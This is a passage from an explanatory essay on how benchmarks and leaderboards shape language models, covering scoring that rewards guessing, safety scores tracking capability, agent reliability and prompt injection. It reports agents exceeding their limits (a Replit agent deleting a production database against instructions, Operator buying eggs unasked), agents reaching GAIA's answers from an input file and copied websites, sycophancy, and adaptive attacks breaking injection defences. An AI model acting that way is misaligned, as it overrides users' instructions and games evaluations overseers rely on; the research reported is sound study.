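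The experiment ran on one type of chip, with one search for each combination of task and model, so the rates are rough. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the degree-2 program reappeared in a different form with almost the same loss of speed, but one of the other gains didn't recur. The study didn't include a search that also scored the held-out cases, so it doesn't show how much of the damage a better score could prevent. The loop always kept the program with the higher score, whereas a company can decide not to release a model that does badly in other ways.

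### Retired language leaderboards

If rankings draw effort away from other properties, closing a leaderboard should free some of that effort. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which had tested thousands of downloadable models on a fixed set of tasks, closed in March 2025. By then its operators had received thousands of comments from users, many about failed evaluations, outdated scores or wrongly labelled models, according to *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024).

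After the Open LLM Leaderboard closed, a developer who had been training for it could turn to another ranking with similar tasks. Zhao and colleagues had counted 1,045 leaderboards for large models, and the Arena's top ranks kept getting more crowded until at least September 2026. The closure is therefore as weak a test of a ranking's effect as the end of the ImageNet contest.

OpenAI, a leading competitor, withdrew from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, though the benchmark stayed open. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can repair real software faults by running tests on the repaired code. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the benchmark) and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that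 leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

These findings suggest that the top of the scale no longer measured skill. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that repaired everything correctly might score only about 84%. To score higher, it would have to write the particular solution that a faulty test accepts, and a model that remembered the published repair would be more likely to do that than one that worked out its own. Competition at the top could then reward memory over skill at the task the benchmark was meant to measure.

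## 2025 and 2026: scores that reward guessing

Most language-model benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason chatbots still produce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

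If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, while abstaining (declining to answer) earns zero. Since p is almost never zero, guessing is almost always the better choice. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of matching a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

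Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 60% if it abstains when unsure, and about 70% if it guesses, with about 30 wrong answers. A model that had learned ten more facts and abstained on the rest would also score 70%, with no wrong answers. Accuracy does not distinguish between these two models, so the number of wrong answers is an unscored property, even though it can be counted from the same test.

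### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed the ten evaluations behind four influential leaderboards to find out how common this kind of scoring is. The leaderboards were HELM's main ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten evaluations gave no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, for example, a response that the model can't repair a fault gets the same score as a broken repair.

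The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but even WildBench gives minimal credit for "I don't know". Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and "I don't know" would probably fall in that range. A fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer could therefore score higher than an honest refusal, although Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the instructions and did not measure how the grader scores refusals.

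Ten evaluations are a small sample, and they were chosen for their influence. Some organisers measure related properties elsewhere. HELM's safety ranking includes a test of social bias in which the correct answer is often that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect score on that measure, so the measure doesn't show how often a model makes things up.

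### A score that makes abstention worthwhile

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points, then a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)·L

from answering. This is greater than zero only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the organisers set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

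L = t/(1 − t)

The table applies this to the model that knows 60 answers and would be guessing at the other 40.

| Confidence needed, t | Penalty per error, L | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Guessing and abstaining earn the same when t is 0.25, the model's chance of guessing correctly. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

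Statisticians have known this rule since at least 1970, and some school and university entrance exams have used it. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that organisers state the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented figure for a lift's weight limit is worse than an invented meaning for an acronym. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores best at some penalties, and one that often guesses scores best at others. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it guesses and score well at all of them.

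### Testing the incentive on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to see how accuracy scoring might discourage a fix for hallucinations. In their deliberately simple fix, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The rounded shares below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

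| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with the fix | Wrong with the fix | Abstained with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The fix cut GPT-5's wrong answers by more than two thirds but also removed some correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. A modest penalty for wrong answers would reverse that decision. Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell by ten percentage points and its wrong answers by 19, so the fix would raise its score if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half the credit given for a correct one. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty would be enough.

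Explaining the scoring in the question also changed the models' behaviour. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 out of 100 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18 when they were told that the scoring favoured answering only above 50% confidence. This took no retraining or fix, so some of their guessing was a default that an instruction could change. But the models remained overconfident. Without the fix, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

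Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often than the other models, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to make its best guess. If all of the gain came from questions it had previously declined to answer, it guessed about a quarter of them correctly. GPT-5 gained only one point from the same instruction, so its lead over Claude shrank from 12 points to four. About two thirds of the original gap therefore reflected willingness to guess.

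Kalai and colleagues report that the fix helped every model at every stated penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is a different method. A more serious problem is that chatbot users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could do well under open rubrics with a model that abstains when the question mentions a penalty and guesses freely otherwise.

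### Training rewards and release decisions

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes two ways an accuracy score could make models guess more. Developers may use the score as a reward during training, or use it afterwards to choose which model to release.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a program rewards those that end in the right number, and training makes similar attempts more likely. "I don't know" is never rewarded, so it becomes rarer wherever some attempts succeed. The habit of guessing can spread to other tasks. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, made models more likely to invent the use of software tools they did not have, even though the training data contained no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training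 models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average across 20 datasets, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models.

Both results fit the claim that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess. But Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they prompted a model to reason, which involves no reward, so some of the damage seems to come from reasoning itself. Even without a leaderboard, a developer might reward correct final answers simply because a program can check them easily. The leaderboard is responsible only to the extent that it influenced the choice of reward.

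Release decisions depend on benchmarks more directly. Suppose a company has trained two versions of a model that both know 60 of the 100 answers, but one happens to guess more. If the company releases whichever has the higher accuracy, users get the one that guesses more, even though nobody rewarded guessing in training. Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows what a developer who followed accuracy would choose in this kind of decision, but it doesn't document any company rejecting a more reliable model.

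There is at least one example of the opposite. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted nearly every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini, which came out later, abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. OpenAI released it anyway. (It may have been better on other benchmarks, so this doesn't show that accuracy had no influence.)

Developers facing much the same benchmarks also made very different choices. Ravikumar took published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024 and recalculated their scores with penalties of 1 and 2 points per error. Five of the eight appear here.

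| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 | −34.1 |

GPT-4o abstained on 1% of the questions and Claude 3 Sonnet on 75%. Accuracy rankings may have pushed both companies towards guessing, but they clearly didn't determine how often each model abstained. In the model of divided effort, Anthropic may have had a larger reward from other sources (v) for avoiding false answers, for example because its customers wanted fewer of them. The difference could also be an accident of how each company trained its models.

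The table also shows a weakness of penalties. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first among the eight models despite answering fewer than 6% of the questions correctly, and a program that never answered would score higher than all eight. Ravikumar therefore suggests that organisers publish results for a range of penalties, along with each model's abstention rate, so that users can see how heavily errors must count before a model is no longer worth using.

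Penalties also make mistakes in the answer key more harmful to scores. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions and in 57% of its virology questions. With a penalty of 3, a model that answers correctly when the key is wrong loses three points instead of gaining one, so it would have scored higher by not answering.

### Other causes of false answers

Language models would make false statements even if benchmarks did not exist. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this tends to produce errors even when every sentence in the training data is true. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Take a collection that is half true statements from the training distribution and half random false ones, and label a statement "true" if the model gives it more than a certain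 probability. If V is the set of valid statements, E the set of false ones, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of text, then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong labels) − |V|/|E| − δ

A model has no pattern from which to learn an obscure person's birthday, so it cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. The rate of wrong labels is high, the second term is tiny, and pre-training tends to keep δ small, so the model must often state false birthdays. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

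This result does not make hallucination inevitable in the finished model, because later training can change how often the model abstains. A model that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would predict text very poorly, so pre-training steers away from it. The theorem explains where false answers come from, and the argument about scoring explains why later training has not removed more of them.

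Other errors have little to do with willingness to guess. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard, and a related model that spells the word out first gets the answer right. A penalty for wrong answers would reduce such errors only if the model could tell it was likely to be wrong. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data.

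Human ratings may also encourage models to bluff, even without any accuracy benchmark. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer confident answers, much as voters on Chatbot Arena favoured long ones. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The SimpleQA experiment shows that models guess less when told about a penalty, but it can't show how much each cause matters, because the models could have learned to guess from accuracy rewards or from human raters.

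Three of the four people who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI when they did the research, and a company that trains chatbots has an interest in blaming tests that other organisations designed. The arithmetic is still correct, but developers themselves decide what to reward in training and which results to announce.

### Rankings that penalise wrong answers

If accuracy scoring is an important cause of guessing, models should guess less once a prominent ranking penalises errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced such a ranking, AA-Omniscience, in late 2025. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, so abstaining scores better than answering wrongly. According to Ravikumar, three of the 36 models first reported scored above zero, so most gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

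Developers have begun to use such scores themselves. In its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a "net score", which Kalai and colleagues describe as one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong one. This suggests that developers pay attention to errors as well as accuracy, but a change in reporting does not show that their models behave differently.

Evidence about later models is thin. The blog Live in the Future relays AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all released after the ranking opened. The blog also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so the 86% presumably excludes the questions it answered correctly and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of abstaining. If these second-hand figures are right, a ranking that penalises wrong answers did not stop a leading developer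 from releasing a model that guessed at most of what it didn't know. The figures don't show whether GPT-5.5 guessed more or less than its predecessors.

Even a clear fall in errors after 2025 would be hard to attribute to AA-Omniscience, because developers were already making progress without it. GPT-5-mini came out before the ranking, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Ravikumar accepts that training for honesty has helped, but still thinks scoring must change to close the remaining gap. That claim is a conjecture, and the improvements so far suggest that better scoring could help without being necessary.

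The available data can't separate the effect of rankings that penalise wrong answers from general progress. A model that knows more makes fewer errors even if it guesses just as readily, and better training methods, customers' complaints and the publicity around Kalai and colleagues' paper all came in the same period. A better comparison would measure how often each developer's successive models, from before and after late 2025, abstain on questions they cannot answer. It would also need questions unlike those in AA-Omniscience, with no penalty stated, to distinguish a general change in behaviour from preparation for one test.

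## 2024 to 2026: reliability and resistance to attack in language models

Language models' benchmark scores have risen quickly, but someone who lets a model answer customers or manage an inbox also needs it to work every time and resist attempts to misuse it. Few leaderboards measure either property. Princeton University researchers, commenting on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that today's benchmark evaluations "focus almost exclusively on measuring capability (accuracy)". Reliability and resistance to misuse could still improve along with benchmark scores, as image classifiers' accuracy on corrupted photographs did.

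### A single score for general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far tests of AI safety measure anything different from general ability. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets larger, a developer can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU and GSM8K. Rescale each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.
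2. Find the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and vⱼ is the benchmark's weight, then the model's capability score is Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ·vⱼ.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety test, and compare the two orders.

A single capability score summarises these benchmarks fairly well because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. It captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of scores. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

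For the last step, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n·(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if both orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If four models come first, second, third and fourth on capability, and the top two swap places on safety, ρ is 0.8. For comparison, two benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low.

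The robustness tests gave very different results. For the image classifiers in the last two rows, ImageNet accuracy served as the capability score.

| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Inference questions written to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | GLUE questions altered to fool earlier models | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | GLUE questions altered by stronger attacks | 0.458 |
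| Human jailbreaks | Prompts written by people to get around a model's refusals | −0.314 |
| Automated jailbreaks | Two sets of such prompts generated by programs | −0.284 and −0.428 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier found hard | 0.979 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Photographs altered by an attack | −0.418 |

More capable models clearly did better on ANLI and AdvGLUE. The altered questions in AdvGLUE measured little that was new, since the ordinary GLUE tasks had a similar correlation with capability (0.617). The negative correlations for jailbreaks need some caution, because with 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction about one time in seven. The safer conclusion is that more capable models were not visibly more resistant to jailbreaks.

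The evidence of a decline is stronger for sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the answer its user seems to prefer. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.668 between capability and resistance to sycophancy. That result doesn't show that leaderboards caused the decline, because more capable models also differed from weaker ones in size, data and training.

### Fixed questions and active attackers

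The questions in ANLI and AdvGLUE don't change when a new model comes out, so a model that is better at inference will get more of them right. Similarly, ImageNet-A may have tested something distinct when it was new, but for later classifiers it is mostly another measure of accuracy.

PGD, like an active attacker, starts again with each new model, which may be why PGD and ImageNet-A gave opposite results. But all the classifiers in this comparison had adversarial training, and their designers could trade clean accuracy for robustness. Some of the negative correlation may come from that choice.

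This explanation fits the jailbreak tests less well. Their prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection, and were written or generated for other models, so they were as fixed as the questions in ANLI. The results may differ because success is defined differently. Ability helps a model answer an inference question correctly, but a jailbreak succeeds when the model uses its ability to help the attacker, and a weak model may resist only because it cannot give a useful answer. Greater ability could then lower the score even if the model's willingness to refuse stayed the same.

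The chat models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlations as training methods change. A rank correlation (ρ) also doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If robustness always rises with capability, ρ is 1 even if the most capable model is barely more robust than the least capable.

### Repeated runs and reworded requests

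Many developers now sell language models as agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. A benchmark usually reports the share of tasks an agent completes, often from a single run. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, whatever the task, and each run is independent. The probability that it handles the same request correctly eight times in a row is

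0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of runs.

A second agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Its accuracy is also 90%, but it has a 90% chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row. A company could give the tenth task to a person and leave the rest to this agent, but it couldn't do that with the first agent, which might fail on any task.

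Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures that can tell these two agents apart. Outcome consistency comes from running each of T tasks several times and calculating

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. A task gets 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the first agent would score 0.64 and the second would score 1. With five runs per task, as in the study, four successes out of five give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five runs are rather few, and an agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

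Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. Dividing by the original accuracy partly corrects for differences in accuracy between agents, which HELM's robustness scores did not do.

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues also ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration measures whether its confidence matches its success rate on average, and discrimination measures whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that is 80% confident about every task and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence cannot help a user decide which results to check.

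### Accuracy and reliability in successive models

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, many of which require browsing the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the study left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of the instructions, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

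Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. According to the same Princeton University group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, gives rates of improvement from an earlier version of the study. Reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one seventh as fast on customer service. These figures are doubtful and may be swapped, because the final version finds larger gains in reliability on customer service than on the general benchmark. They also predate a correction to the consistency formula, which had scored a task 0 unless all five runs ended the same way.

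Princeton also found that its agents had access to GAIA's answers. An input file contained them, and many agents went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. If newer models were better at finding the answers, the earlier version would have overstated the growth in accuracy. The group has since removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites.

The tracker's scores also allow a newer comparison like Ren and colleagues', using accuracy on the two benchmarks instead of a general capability score. The figures below are calculated from the tracker's results for all 15 agents. The five least accurate agents completed 33% of tasks on average, and the five most accurate completed 77%.

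| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | Average of the five least accurate | Average of the five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

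More accurate agents are usually more reliable overall, but agents differ much less in reliability than in accuracy. Accuracy has no clear relationship with prompt robustness. Its relationship with discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, could be due to chance, since there were only 15 agents. The most accurate agent, at 80%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so its confidence would hardly help a user identify which tasks had gone wrong.

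Part of the overall relationship is built into the measures. Overall reliability is the average of three scores, for consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference between the two groups in the table. The tracker's figure for it is always the same as its Brier score, which is

1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the agent's confidence in result i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claimed to be 100% sure would get a score equal to its accuracy. As it became more accurate, its predictability would rise even though it had learned nothing about its own limits. The same is true of the calibration score. Ren and colleagues had already found that Brier scores correlated at 0.955 with accuracy among chat models, and they recommended against using them to compare the calibration of different models.

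Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, though less directly. An agent can be most inconsistent when it succeeds on about half of all tasks, and must be fairly consistent when its accuracy is very high or very low. The least accurate agent in the tracker completed 16.7% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, presumably because it failed most tasks every time.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, but these two effects show that the design only partly worked. This strengthens their main finding, because the improvement in reliability that accuracy doesn't explain is even smaller than the improvement in the overall scores.

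However, the size of the gap depends on how one measures progress. Between the two groups in the table, accuracy rises by 44 percentage points and reliability by 12, but reliability starts much higher and so has less room to rise. Accuracy covers about two thirds of its remaining distance to a perfect score, and reliability about 44%. By this measure, reliability still improves more slowly than accuracy, but at well over one seventh of the rate.

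In *New Paper*, their own account of the earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend they had then observed continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also concede that nobody may care about reliability once accuracy is high enough, although they think that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy where mistakes have serious consequences.

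### Whether developers neglect reliability

Of the four aspects of reliability, Rabanser and colleagues report clear progress in calibration and in avoiding rule violations, but little in consistency or discrimination. They suggest that developers deliberately trained for the first two, but note that companies don't disclose enough about their training to confirm this. Better calibration could also be partly a side effect of accuracy, for the reason given above. The slow progress in consistency and discrimination could mean that developers neglected them, or that developers worked hard on them and found them difficult to improve.

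There is some evidence that work on accuracy can reduce consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger model can approach a task in more ways, so its runs vary more. The agents they tested tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. In the model of divided effort, lower consistency in larger models would make the direct effect of accuracy work (s) negative when the extra accuracy comes from size. But the most accurate agents in the tracker were also among the most consistent, so other improvements must have offset any such effect.

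Customers already give developers reasons to care about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues describe two failures that drew publicity. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change it. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought some for $31.43 without asking him first. Such publicity strengthens the incentive to improve reliability, independently of rankings (v). Rabanser and colleagues also observe that this incentive depends on the product. Coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers check their suggestions, whereas a customer-service agent's mistakes reach the customer directly.

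Legal liability may also push developers to make models more reliable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell customers, according to an American Bar Association article cited by Rabanser and colleagues. Rabanser and colleagues also want organisations to require minimum reliability scores before deployment, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Because this is only a proposal, it can't explain progress that developers have already made.

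A ranking may soon give developers another reason to improve reliability. The Princeton group plans to launch a reliability index, which it hopes will lead developers to invest in reliability, and its tracker already ranks agents. If scoring affects what developers optimise, consistency and discrimination should improve faster after the index becomes well known than they did from 2024 to 2026. But developers could also learn to do well on the index's particular tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores could create a false sense of security.

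### Prompt injection

Unlike the tests in the reliability study, prompt injection involves an attacker, whose instructions appear in text that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her email, and one of the messages might tell the agent to send her files to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wants.

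Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than the fixed attacks in a benchmark. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks with attacks adapted to each. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero. For two of the prompt injection defences, the success rate was as low as 1% with the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark, but above 95% with adapted attacks.

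Even without adapting, an attacker gains a lot from repetition. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The defender is in the same position as the agent that had to succeed eight times in a row, but the attacker decides how many runs there are.

Nasr and colleagues used large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computing that took. An ordinary attacker might succeed less often. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their success rates are not comparable across the 12 defences. The results still follow the same pattern as earlier work on image classifiers, where adaptive attacks broke most published defences.

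A fall in attack success rate on a fixed test can have more than one cause. Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and their results. If the success rate on a fixed set of injected instructions falls from 20% in one card to 1% in the next, the newer model may be better at ignoring injected instructions in general. It may also have learned to recognise attacks like those in the set, perhaps because the developer trained it on them. Testing both models with new attacks could distinguish these explanations, provided that the attackers had equal time and access to each model.

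Showing that public reporting caused the improvement would be harder still. If a developer began to publish the rate only once it had a good result, the improvement came first. Researchers would need to run the same private attacks on models from before and after the first report, and check whether the rate fell faster afterwards. Companies that sell agents also have a commercial reason to block prompt injection, since customers won't give an agent access to their email if strangers can control it. Researchers could therefore compare developers that published the rate with competitors that didn't, because both face the same commercial pressure.

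Developers have evidently not ignored the problem. Several researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper is about breaking defences, which does not improve a model's place on an accuracy leaderboard.

### The case for simpler robustness tests

Robustness researchers can also focus too much on scores. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame much of the field's slow progress over the past decade on pursuing better benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. They fear that research on language models will repeat the pattern because its tests are worse.

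An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but judging an attack on a chatbot requires deciding whether the answer is harmful, and people disagree about that. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which may be unreliable or change when its owner updates it. Some benchmarks also combine very different harms in one score. For instance, they may count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A model could then score poorly even if no attack changed its behaviour.

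Weak automated attacks also make it hard to measure a language model's resistance to attack. Programs that attack image classifiers almost always succeed against an undefended network, so a failure suggests either that a defence works or that the test contains a mistake. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence, so a low success rate may mean only that the attack was poor. People still find successful attacks on these models more easily than programs do.

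Schwinn and colleagues propose measuring one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download, with shared benchmarks and community leaderboards. Although they criticise a narrow focus on numbers, they object mainly to numbers that nobody could check or compare, and a leaderboard with common rules could make checking and comparing easier.

Nasr and colleagues want stronger tests, but their strongest ones need skilled people, a lot of computing power and a new plan for each defence, so other researchers can't easily repeat them or compare the results. A simple fixed test is easy to repeat but can miss most of a model's weaknesses, as the rates of 1% and 95% show. A leaderboard for language models could combine the two approaches, as RobustBench does for image classifiers, at least for models that outsiders can download and attack freely. For closed models, the owner would have to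 give attackers enough access to make a low attack success rate meaningful.
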